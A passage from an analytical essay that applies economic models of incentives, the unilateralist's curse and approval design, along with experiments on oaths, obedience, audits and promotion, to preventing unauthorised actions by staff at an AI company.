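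Promotion adds competition between colleagues. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analyse pay that depends on an employee's rank rather than her output. In the simplest version, which Maloney (2003) sets out in teaching notes, two identical competitors try to win the larger of two prizes. Each increases her effort until the cost of a little more equals the resulting increase in her chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the prizes. Lazear and Rosen show that if workers are risk-neutral, paying by rank can produce the same efficient effort as paying for output. Paying by rank appeals to managers because they need to know only who did better, not by how much.

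But employees can also improve their rank in ways that don't help the firm. Lowering a rival's score by ten points improves Ruth's rank as much as raising her own by ten. If she can edit her rival's training data, or not mention a bug she has noticed in his code, the contest gives her a reason to do so. A larger gap between the prizes strengthens that reason, so it increases both honest effort and sabotage.

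A contest can also reward reckless gambles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ruth is five points behind her rival shortly before the promotion decision. If both continue with safe projects, she will lose. An unapproved training run has a 30% chance of gaining her ten points and a 70% chance of losing her twenty. On average it loses eleven points, which is bad for the company, but it raises her chance of promotion from zero to 30%. If the promotion is worth $0.5 million to her, the gamble is worth $0.15 million. That is less than her expected loss of $0.26 million when her equity is at stake, but more than her expected loss of $0.06 million when a rival company would replace that equity.

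### Work that nobody measures

Most jobs include some tasks that are easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, use this to explain why a firm may pay fixed wages even when it has good measures of output and its staff respond strongly to incentive pay. Suppose Ruth divides her week between increasing use of her company's AI assistant, which the company measures, and checking the assistant's medical answers, which it doesn't. On a flat salary, she has no financial reason to prefer either task. If the company adds a bonus worth $100 for each hour she spends on increasing use, she gives up $100 for every hour she spends checking. A larger bonus would lead her to neglect checking even more.

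Neglecting a task becomes unsanctioned action when the task is required, such as a safety test or a request for approval. Staff can do this without wanting to break a rule. An engineer whose performance review counts launches will see a two-day wait for the policy lead as two lost days, and may sincerely come to think of the wait as a formality.

One remedy is to measure compliance as well, but a crude measure can make things worse. If the company counted approvals, staff could raise their totals by requesting approval for trivial changes, which would leave the policy lead less time for the important ones. Weaker bonuses avoid the distortion, but staff put in less effort. A company can also divide the work so that the people who test a model have no bonus that depends on releasing it.

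### Norms as a cost

All of these models assume that employees break a rule whenever they would gain from it. *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2005) instead starts from the observation that organisations try to change what their members want to be. It opens with the first day at the West Point military academy, where new cadets have their hair cut off, give up their own clothes and repeat a salute to an older cadet until they get it right.

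In a later paper, Akerlof and Kranton (2008), in *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups*, write a worker's utility as

U = ln y − e − t × |e* − e|,

where y is income, e is effort, e* is the ideal effort for someone with her identity, and t is how much she minds departing from that ideal. If she is below the ideal, one more unit of effort costs her 1 and saves her t. When t is greater than 1, she works up to the ideal with no bonus and nobody watching. When t is less than 1, the norm doesn't do the whole job, but it reduces the incentive that the firm has to provide.

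The same idea applies to unsanctioned acts. Let N be how much Ruth would mind, in dollars, doing something that a person like her doesn't do. She refrains when p × L + N ≥ G. With an expected loss of $0.06 million, an N of only $0.04 million is enough for her to refuse the $0.1 million offer. Unlike the expected loss, N does not depend on p.

Supervision may weaken this protection. The employer in Akerlof and Kranton's model can choose whether to appoint a supervisor who observes workers and reports on them. If such a supervisor increased the chance of catching Ruth from 20% to 30%, her expected loss would rise by $0.03 million. But if she resented the distrust and identified less with the company, N might fall by more than that. Nobody can observe N directly, so an economist could explain almost any behaviour afterwards by assuming the right value. Researchers can test the model only by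 changing something that should affect identity, such as an oath or a code of conduct, and measuring what people do.

### Conscience, recruitment and coercion

The models differ in which of the four motives they can represent.

| Model | Motives it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence condition and deferred pay | Private gain; recruitment for money | Shortcuts by people who don't expect punishment |
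| Career concerns | Private gain through reputation; shortcuts that produce visible results | Acts that no future employer would learn about |
| Promotion tournaments | Private gain through rank | Acts that don't affect promotion |
| Multitask incentives | Well-meant shortcuts; private gain through bonuses | Deliberate harm unrelated to the job's targets |
| Identity | Conscience; shortcuts that colleagues accept; restraint on private gain | Threats from outsiders |

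When Ruth acts from conscience, G also includes avoiding the distress of leaving the approved instructions in place, which may matter more to her than any salary. She may also act under her own name, and then p is already 1 and better monitoring cannot raise it.

The threat of dismissal has some effect on people with weaker convictions, though not always a useful one. Peirce (1981), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Labor Market*, argues that how much a government official loses by acting independently depends on his best job outside the agency. An official who might resign if he had good alternatives may instead protect his career by writing reports he doesn't believe. Large amounts of unvested equity could have the same effect in an AI company. They would discourage some staff from making unauthorised changes, but would also discourage some from telling their superiors that a model is dangerous.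 The few who are most certain, rightly or wrongly, would act anyway.

An outsider who wants to recruit Ruth with money would have to pay her at least p × L. Her equity raises this minimum from $0.06 million to $0.26 million, which might deter a petty criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. If the service's training cut the chance of detection from one in five to one in twenty, the minimum would fall to $0.065 million.

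The threat of dismissal can even help an outsider coerce an employee. Suppose Ruth once sold a minor document, and the buyer now threatens to expose her unless she copies something more valuable. Exposure would cost her $1.3 million for certain, while copying the file carries an expected loss of $0.26 million, not counting any later demands from the buyer. The more deferred pay she has, the stronger his hold over her. A company could weaken that hold by promising leniency to employees who report themselves early, although this would also reduce the penalty they expect when they first consider selling something.

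## Models of acting alone and of shared approval

The models of pay describe employees who gain by breaking a rule. But an employee who wants exactly what her company wants can still do harm if she misjudges a decision, and this becomes more likely as more people are able to make the decision alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups in which everyone means well and any one member can take a step that affects all the others. Such groups take too many harmful steps, because the member who most overestimates the benefit decides for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of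 farmland.

### One mistaken optimist

Suppose an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, each person wrongly favours a harmful act with probability

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of them acts is

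P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, then p is about 16%. With only four people, P is about 50%.

The same formula applies to a large engineering team. Suppose that fifty engineers at Ruth's company can each release a harmful change to the assistant, and that each has an independent 5% chance of judging the change good. The chance that all fifty hold back is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 92%. A manager who assessed the engineers one at a time would find that each was right 95% of the time and might see no problem.

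None of these engineers is selfish or biased. They underestimate the change as often as they overestimate it, but those who underestimate it do nothing, so their errors have no effect. The average of the fifty estimates would probably be close to the truth and would get closer as the team grew, while the highest estimate would get further from it.

The curse is milder if someone can undo the act. Ruth's colleagues could restore the old instructions on medicines within minutes, although some customers might already have followed the new ones. Nobody could recall model weights that an engineer had posted online.

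### What a second signature adds

Suppose the company now requires each engineer to get one colleague's agreement before releasing the change. If the colleague judges independently and is also wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, and the chance that at least one of the fifty engineers releases the harmful change falls to about 12%. But the colleague may trust the engineer, or she may have picked him because he rarely objects. If he approves half of all mistaken proposals, the chance is about 72%, although the log still shows two signatures.

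| What a mistaken engineer needs before she can act | Chance that one engineer gets the change through | Chance that at least one of fifty does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's agreement | 5% | 92% |
| Agreement of one independent reviewer | 0.25% | 12% |
| Agreement of one reviewer who accepts half of all mistaken proposals | 2.5% | 72% |
| Agreement of four such reviewers, each deciding separately | 0.3% | 14% |
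| Agreement of any number of reviewers, when half of the mistakes rest on a report that misleads them all and they catch the rest | 2.5% | 72% |
| Agreement of any one of five independent reviewers, whom she can ask in turn | 1.1% | 43% |

Independence therefore matters more than the number of signatures. Four pliable reviewers are slightly worse than one independent reviewer. A well-known theorem holds that a majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors err independently. But jurors usually hear the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. Dietrich and List discuss this problem in courts and expert panels in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Similarly, if five managers approve a training run after reading the same one-page summary by the researcher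 who wants it, all five approvals depend on that researcher's account of the facts.

A second approval can also make both people less careful. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which two fallible judges must both accept a project with organisations in which either can accept it alone. If both must accept, it is best for each to apply a somewhat lower standard, because the other will also check the project, but they can relax too far. If the engineers and their reviewers relied on each other so much that both error rates rose from 5% to 10%, the chance of a harmful release would be about 40% instead of 12%. If both error rates rose to about 22%, the chance would be back at 92%, the same as without a second approval.

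### Good changes that review blocks

The same arithmetic applies to beneficial acts. Suppose the approved instructions on medicines contain a dangerous error, and each of the fifty engineers has a 5% chance of recognising it. If any of them may correct it alone, there is a 92% chance that somebody will. If each engineer first needs the agreement of an independently chosen reviewer, who also has a 5% chance of recognising the error, the chance of a correction falls to 12%. The review requirement therefore prevents most corrections that only a few people would recognise as necessary, as well as most harmful changes.

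A good review process does better than this because people can explain their reasoning. An engineer who has found a wrong dose can show her reviewer the medical reference. If that persuades him nine times in ten, while mistaken proposals still persuade him only one time in twenty, the chance of a correction rises to about 90% and the chance of a harmful release stays at 12%. A company therefore wants reviewers who have the expertise and access to the evidence they need to tell good arguments from bad ones.

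Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice between the two kinds of organisation depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose that each of two reviewers independently approves 80% of good changes and 5% of harmful ones. They will then disagree about 32% of the good changes and 9.5% of the harmful ones. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, requiring both approvals instead of either one is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad change is at least 3.4 times the benefit of a good one. If nine proposals in ten are good, the harm must be at least about 30 times the benefit. A company could easily justify the stricter rule for moving model weights, but probably not for rewording a greeting. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) applies similar reasoning to how many members a committee should have and how many of them should have to agree.

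Requiring unanimous approval creates the opposite problem, because one person who wrongly judges a good action to be harmful can block it. If five people must all approve a good change and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is about a 23% chance that it will be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse, and give the vetoes of the permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

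### Should a well-meaning employee defer?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to do this. The simplest is for everyone to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow, and people may still disagree. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as it might be if an engineer had found a way to steal the model's weights.

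Another remedy is for each person to lower her estimate of how good the act is, on the assumption that she is the most optimistic of everyone who could take it. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar adjustment, because the winner has often overestimated what the item is worth. In one version of the model, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and values average zero. One person deciding alone should act if her estimate is above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. The adjustment makes less sense if the others have never considered the question. The fact that forty-nine other engineers left the medicine instructions alone is evidence against Ruth's edit only if they had read them.

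The last remedy changes how she acts but not what she believes, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". She could follow existing laws and institutions, accept a majority vote, or, when she can't consult anyone, act only if she expects most of the people able to act would vote in favour. American microbiologists agreed on their own procedure in 1974, suspending recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety at the Asilomar conference the following February. In a company, following existing institutions usually means leaving the decision to whoever the rules authorise. This removes the curse inside the company but not between companies. If several developers each follow their own approval procedure, the one that most underestimates a danger may still go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about nations that follow only their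 own laws.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a case against their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the other people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might properly include outsiders, who could have favoured publication, and that people may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones. They also concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, if other pressures were already making people too obedient.

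*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that employers and peers still punish dissent, for instance by withholding funding and promotion, and that most people are inclined to conform anyway. A general duty to defer would add to these pressures. One commenter objects that the model assumes everyone is pursuing the common good, whereas many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. This objection also applies to AI companies, because colleagues who hold a lot of equity are not neutral judges of whether a profitable AI model is safe. Another commenter points out that if most people take their opinion from one authority, the majority amounts to a single judgment, and recommends that people think independently but act together.

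How much the curse matters also depends on what happens after the decision. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should probably pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse is a concern mainly where no such safeguards exist, as with rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. On this view, the duty to defer seems to vary with the stakes. An engineer could reasonably try a reversible idea in a test environment without consulting many colleagues, but she should not release a model's weights when only she is convinced that it would be safe.

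### Formal and real authority

All of this assumes that the reviewer can judge the proposal, but many superiors can't. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for a good project and proposes one, while his superior tries to learn about the projects herself. If she succeeds, she chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves his proposal, because their interests overlap enough that approving it is better for her than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, although she could have overruled him.

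Suppose that Daniel, a research manager at Ruth's company, must approve every large training run. He receives thirty requests a week. A proper check, including reading the code and tracing the data, takes two hours, and he has ten hours a week for checks, so he can do five. Nine runs in ten gain the company $1 million, and one in ten loses it $2 million. An unchecked run therefore gains $0.7 million on average, so he approves the other twenty-five unread. An average week would include three bad runs, but he would stop only one every two weeks. An auditor who looked only at signatures would find nothing wrong, because Daniel had authorised every run that went ahead.

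Daniel's approach stops making sense once a bad run costs more than $9 million, because an unchecked run then loses money on average. At that point he should refuse every run he can't check. He might approve them anyway, because the company or the public would bear most of the losses from a disaster, while researchers would blame him personally for delays.

Several other circumstances shift real authority to subordinates. If a decision is urgent, the superior investigates only briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose project might be rejected could therefore benefit from proposing it late, unless the superior treats lateness as a warning sign. Having several superiors can also reduce scrutiny, since each gets only part of the benefit of checking and hopes that another will do it. But several people who each check a little can also learn more than one overworked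 person. Subordinates may also withhold information. A researcher whose aims differ from her manager's gains little by helping him understand a project that he might then reject.

However, closer checking gives researchers less reason to work hard on their proposals, because they expect Daniel to overrule them more often. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm can benefit from giving managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, since this guarantees the subordinates some freedom. But they distinguish this from monitoring for acts that everyone already knows are wrong, such as embezzlement, where more checking improves behaviour. Daniel could therefore check strictly whether a run uses forbidden data or exceeds its budget, and leave most scientific choices to the researchers.

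A company can also let staff act first, then review the decision and reverse it only if the harm outweighs the drawbacks of reversing it. This would suit an on-call engineer's repair of a live system at night, but not a transfer of model weights to someone outside the company.

### What Daniel needs in order to stop a run

Daniel's approval will change what researchers do only if he can learn something they haven't told him. If he sees only the researchers' summary, he can judge only how persuasive it is. He therefore needs access to the code, the data and the test results, and ideally a technical adviser who doesn't work on the project.

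He also needs time, which the company can provide by sending him fewer requests. If it let researchers start small runs without him and he received only the five most dangerous requests each week, he could check them all. Researchers would have to submit these early enough for him to finish before their reserved computers became available. AI agents that write code and propose experiments could make his shortage of time much worse.

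Daniel's independence depends partly on who chooses him and who pays him. Researchers who can pick their own approver will tend to pick the most agreeable one, so the company should assign approvers. It should also avoid basing his bonus on the number of runs his group completes. He should write down his view before he learns what the other reviewers think.

Finally, Daniel must be able to stop a run. Software could prevent a run from starting without his approval, much as some armed forces design equipment so that one person can't operate it alone. He should also be able to halt a run that turns out to differ from the request. His superiors need to support him when he refuses. If the head of research usually reverses his refusals within an hour, Daniel will learn to stop refusing, and researchers will stop preparing for his questions. If the head of research is the mistaken optimist, Daniel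 needs a way to reach somebody above her.

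## Experiments on oaths, codes, obedience, audits and promotion

The economic models allow for shame, loyalty and fear of an audit, but they can't show how strong these are. An experimenter can find out by having some people swear an oath or expect an audit and comparing them with others. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference in behaviour is probably due to the oath or audit rather than to differences between the people. Many experiments also measure the total rule-breaking in a group, including acts that nobody could trace to one person.

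### Bankers and coin tosses

Akerlof and Kranton's work suggests that people follow the norms of whichever identity is on their minds, so reminding them of their job should bring out that job's norms. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. A random half answered questions about their work, such as their function at the bank, and the others answered questions about their leisure, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but the researchers paid only those whose total at least matched that of a randomly drawn participant in an earlier trial.

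Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but an honest group should win about half its coin tosses. The leisure group reported 51.6% wins and the work group 58.2%. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of the work group cheated. Questions about work didn't significantly change the results for 133 employees from other industries, nor did questions about banking for 222 students. Cohn and colleagues therefore blame banking culture. According to the University of Zurich's summary, the study doesn't show that bankers are dishonest in general or that the whole industry has such a culture.

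Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the task with 768 commercial bankers in the Asia Pacific region and the Middle East. Those who had answered questions about work reported 54.5% wins and the others 53.3%, a difference that is not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published averages, these results fit a true effect between about −1 and +4 percentage points. The original study was so small that its results fit anything from almost 0 to 13 points. The two studies are compatible, but the effect is probably well below the original 6.6 points, if it exists.

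Rahwan and colleagues also report that employees from other industries in the original study claimed 57.8% wins, almost the same share as the bankers who had been thinking about work. The original result might therefore be due as much to unusually honest bankers in the leisure group as to dishonest bankers in the work group. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues that the design also leaves open the possibility that the bankers in the work group behaved as their profession requires.

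The later study has its own weaknesses. In the Middle East, the reminder may not have worked. Of the 71 bankers there who had answered questions about work, 47 completed a word ending in "ock" as "clock" and only two as "stock". According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers also approached 27 financial institutions, and only two agreed to take part. Those two may have agreed because they were confident in their staff. Studies of AI companies could have the same problem, since a company that suspects its engineers routinely skip approvals has little reason to let researchers in.

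### A code of ethics for developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics to guide decisions at work, including those of software developers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and to say what they would do in 11 dilemmas. About half first read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference in any of the dilemmas.

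Two of the dilemmas are close to decisions that AI company staff face. In one, which resembles a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, a developer can copy data to a personal drive to work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would do this, as did six of the 56 who had not. In the other, which resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 43% of the professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 38% of the rest.

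The study could easily have missed a useful effect, because on the Volkswagen question it was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 27 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also read a message about ethics, so the experiment shows how much a detailed code adds to a general statement, not how much it adds to no message at all. More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The study was not designed to test this, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but a company might reasonably teach its engineers about real cases as well as principles.

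### Oaths

Unlike a code, an oath requires the person to make a promise. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) compared 21 oaths in an online game with 21,506 British and American participants. Players earned money in a sorting task, reported their earnings and paid 35% of that amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. On average, players reported 82.3% of their earnings without an oath and 86.2% with one.

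Ten of the oaths had a statistically significant effect, raising the reported share by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective one named the specific act, asking players to promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It reduced the proportion of players who under-reported from 31.3% to 18.5%. An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden did nearly as well, while appeals to trust or to the player's good character had little effect. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues could not show that any of the other 20 oaths was better than the plainest one, so the evidence for specific wording is only suggestive. They also cite an earlier analysis of 124 results that found an effect about three times as large, probably in part because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

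Players who swore immediately before reporting their income declared slightly more of it (87.4%) than those who swore before earning it (85.0%). This suggests that Ruth's company should ask her, just before she changes the instructions on medicines, to type that she has the policy lead's written approval. She would then find it harder to tell herself that nobody cares about the rule, so the measure is best suited to preventing well-meant shortcuts. The players swore only once, however, and the effect might wear off if Ruth types the same sentence every week for a year.

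The Netherlands requires everyone who works in finance to take a banker's oath. In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent professional auditors to ask 201 Dutch financial advisers for advice in a situation where the bank's interests conflicted with the customer's. Some auditors first mentioned the oath. The plan for the experiment, *Moral nudges and financial advice*, also called for some auditors to give an unrelated ethical reminder and others to give none. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor referred directly to the oath, but the effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had expected.

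All Dutch advisers must take the oath, so the experiment measures only the effect of being reminded of it, not the effect of taking it. A customer who mentions the oath may also seem like someone who would complain about bad advice. If so, part of the effect came from fear of detection rather than conscience.

### Harmful orders

A chain of command relies on people obeying authority, and psychologists have mostly studied obedience to harmful orders. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men for what he described as a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an accomplice, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. Even so, 26 of the 40 men continued to the last switch, marked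 450 volts.

Milgram then varied the arrangement, and described the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

| Arrangement | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter gives orders in the room | 26 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow participants, both accomplices, refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0 of 20 |
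| An accomplice presses the switch while the participant does another task | 37 of 40 |

When the two experimenters disagreed, 18 of the 20 participants stopped at exactly that point. A company that requires both its chief executive and its safety officer to approve a release could benefit from the same reaction, but only if staff learn of the disagreement. If the two settle it in private, the engineers receive a single order.

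In the telephone version, some participants gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered and told him they were obeying. Giving orders from a distance thus led to hidden disobedience, which in this case was the humane choice. The last row is more worrying for AI companies, where many people contribute to a decision without carrying it out. An engineer who only prepares the data for a dangerous model may find it easy to continue because somebody else will start the training run.

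Fellow dissenters may do less to help people refuse than Milgram's figures suggest. For *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger stopped the procedure at 150 volts to spare participants distress, and recorded who was ready to go on. Of the 40 participants who saw nobody refuse, 28 were ready to continue, compared with 19 of the 30 who watched one other person refuse. That difference is small enough to be chance. Milgram had used two dissenters, who left later and one after the other, so a single objector may not be enough.

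It is also unclear how many of Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Gina Perry and colleagues analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. The published figures may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger on command. They are still some evidence of how obedience changes when the authority is absent or divided, provided that disbelief was about equally common in each version.

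### The nurses

Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience among professionals at their usual work. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), a man posing as a doctor they didn't know telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and the hospital did not allow nurses to act on such an order by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the pills, which were in fact harmless, before an observer stopped them.

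These nurses were obedient, but what they tried to do was unsanctioned, because hospital rules did not authorise the caller to give the order in that way. An employee who defers to anyone who sounds senior can be easier for an outsider to exploit than one who argues. If a man telephoned Ruth at night, said he worked for the chief executive and told her to change the medicine instructions at once, her habit of following orders would help him.

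Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson suspected that Hofling's nurses had complied because they did not know the drug and had no chance to talk to anyone. In their experiment, reported in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), nurses were told to give an overdose of Valium, a drug they knew well, and could consult each other as usual. Only two of the 18 were prepared to give it.

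The contrast is large, but it can't show which change was responsible. Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the nurses' opportunity to consult colleagues, and 11 years had passed, during which nurses may have become readier to question doctors. Either change to the experiment could plausibly have mattered, since a nurse who knows the usual dose has her own reason to doubt the order, and a colleague can confirm that the doubt is sensible. Varying the two separately in an experiment could help a company decide whether to spend more on training or on staffing.

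Until someone runs such an experiment, doing both would be prudent where a mistake would be serious. On-call engineers are most exposed when they are new to a system and working on it alone at night. Ruth's company could give her a second engineer to call, and require her to confirm unusual orders by calling a number she already has.

Hofling's team also asked other nurses and nursing students to imagine the telephone call, and nearly all said they would refuse, which was far more resistance than the nurses on the wards showed. The developers in McNamara's study also reported only what they would do, so they too may have overstated their resistance. Others besides the 11 who admitted that they might take data home might also do so.

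### Audits in Indonesian villages

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken tested whether a higher chance of detection reduces theft. The experiment covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly check their project and that the results would be read out at a public meeting.

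Olken measured theft independently of the auditors' findings. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and his team compared what it should have cost with what each village said it had spent. In villages that expected no special audit, more than a quarter of the spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

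So even when an audit was certain, most of the theft continued. One reason is that the auditors mostly found faulty procedures, such as missing receipts, which seldom gave a prosecutor enough evidence to convict anybody. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of an inspection rose from 4% to 100%, but the chance of identifying and punishing a thief rose by much less. Some officials also changed their methods, since audited projects employed more of their relatives.

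An AI company could copy both the treatment and the measurement. It could announce that an auditor will check every change to the medicine instructions next quarter, and leave another set of instructions under the usual spot checks. It would need a record of changes that doesn't depend on engineers' reports or audit findings, since more audits turn up more breaches.

### Promotion in a health service

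In *Promotions and Productivity*, Erika Deserranno and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with Sierra Leone's health ministry on community health workers, who visit households and can be promoted to supervisor. In randomly chosen areas, the ministry tied promotion to performance. Elsewhere it kept the existing system, in which performance counted for less. The researchers separately told some workers how much supervisors earned.

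Health workers did more when promotion depended on performance, especially if they expected it to bring a large pay rise. When promotion didn't depend on performance, learning that supervisors earned much more made them less productive, apparently because they resented the gap. A larger pay rise on promotion can therefore reduce effort if staff think the wrong people are promoted.

This experiment measured effort, such as household visits, not unauthorised acts. It supports the claim that people respond to what managers reward, but the Sierra Leone results don't show whether promoting engineers who wait for approval would discourage shortcuts.

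### From pennies to model weights

None of these experiments tested AI company staff. The closest participants were McNamara's professional developers, who answered questions about an imaginary employer. The other participants differ from Ruth and Daniel in ways that affect some conclusions more than others.

The stakes were usually tiny. In the oath experiment, 5,398 players under-reported their income and evaded £737.96 in tax, or about 14 pence each. A promise that makes somebody give up 14 pence may have no effect on someone offered $100,000 by a drug company. Rahwan and colleagues point to evidence that people cheat about as much for larger rewards as for smaller ones, but researchers can rarely afford rewards large enough to change a participant's life. The players in these games also weren't risking their careers.

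The tax game and the coin tosses also took only minutes, whereas an employee may spend months planning to copy a model's weights, or may come to it gradually through minor breaches. Someone who has planned a theft for months has already broken several promises and would probably type another without meaning it. Oaths also appeal to honesty, and a person acting from conscience may feel that her breach serves it. The experiments on oaths and codes are therefore most informative about small temptations and careless shortcuts, and provide very little evidence about recruited spies.

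Experiments on the rarest acts would need too many people to be feasible. Suppose one employee in a thousand steals something important each year and a new control would halve that rate. A researcher would need about 47,000 employees with the control and another 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement within a year, even if every theft came to light. If instead 10% of staff skip a required approval in a year and the control halves that figure, about 430 people in each group would be enough.

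A large AI company could therefore test its controls against common breaches. It could randomly assign engineers to type a specific promise before changing a live system, or to have a named colleague they can ring at night. Its security team could also phone staff with fake urgent orders, much as MITRE's investigators sent fake recruitment messages, and count how many people check with someone before acting. Such tests would show whether a control changes everyday conduct, but the company would still have to judge from cases whether people who skip fewer approvals are also less likely to steal weights.

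## Statistical studies of civil services, financial advisers and police

Personnel files, complaint registers and expert surveys cover thousands of people over whole careers, with real jobs at risk, which experiments usually cannot do. But these people were not randomly assigned to their circumstances. Officials with good promotion prospects may differ in other ways from those with poor ones, and a police team may receive many complaints simply because it works in a rough district. Researchers therefore look for events, such as a new retirement age or a merger, that changed people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their honesty.

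These studies bear on three claims that matter to an AI company: that hiring on merit prevents more misconduct than job security does, that dismissal is a weaker check on misconduct when other employers hire the offender, and that colleagues influence conduct as much as formal rules do.

The misconduct in these studies is mostly bribery, theft and the cheating of customers, which differ from the acts that worry Ruth's employer. Bribery, theft and cheating usually have a victim who may complain, whereas nobody outside the company might ever notice a copied file. People also commit them for money, so the studies contain little about well-meant shortcuts and almost nothing about conscience. Offenders often repeat these acts, whereas an engineer needs to steal a model's weights only once. The results therefore apply best to an employee who regularly sells access or habitually skips approvals.

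### Merit and job security

Several features of a career civil service might keep officials honest, including entry by merit, promotion from within, secure jobs and decent pay. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (1999), Rauch and Evans tried to separate the effects of these features. They sent 231 experts questionnaires about the main economic ministries of 35 countries and got 126 complete responses. Their merit index combined the share of senior officials who had entered by examination with the share of the remaining senior officials who had degrees. A second index covered internal promotion and length of career, and a third compared official salaries with private ones. They measured corruption with ratings that risk agencies sell to international investors.

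Among countries with similar incomes, those with more merit recruitment had better corruption ratings. A country one standard deviation higher on the merit index had a rating about a third of a standard deviation better, on average. The career index had a slightly weaker association, which was no longer statistically significant once Rauch and Evans included merit in the same analysis. Salaries showed no clear effect on corruption. The salary result fits an earlier model by Rauch in which salaries were secondary, but that model ranked internal promotion above merit.

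The evidence that merit matters more than job security is weaker than it sounds. Countries that recruit on merit also tend to offer long careers, and 35 countries are too few to separate the two effects precisely. Merit was also clearly associated with only one of the two corruption ratings, although the other may have included bribes between private firms.

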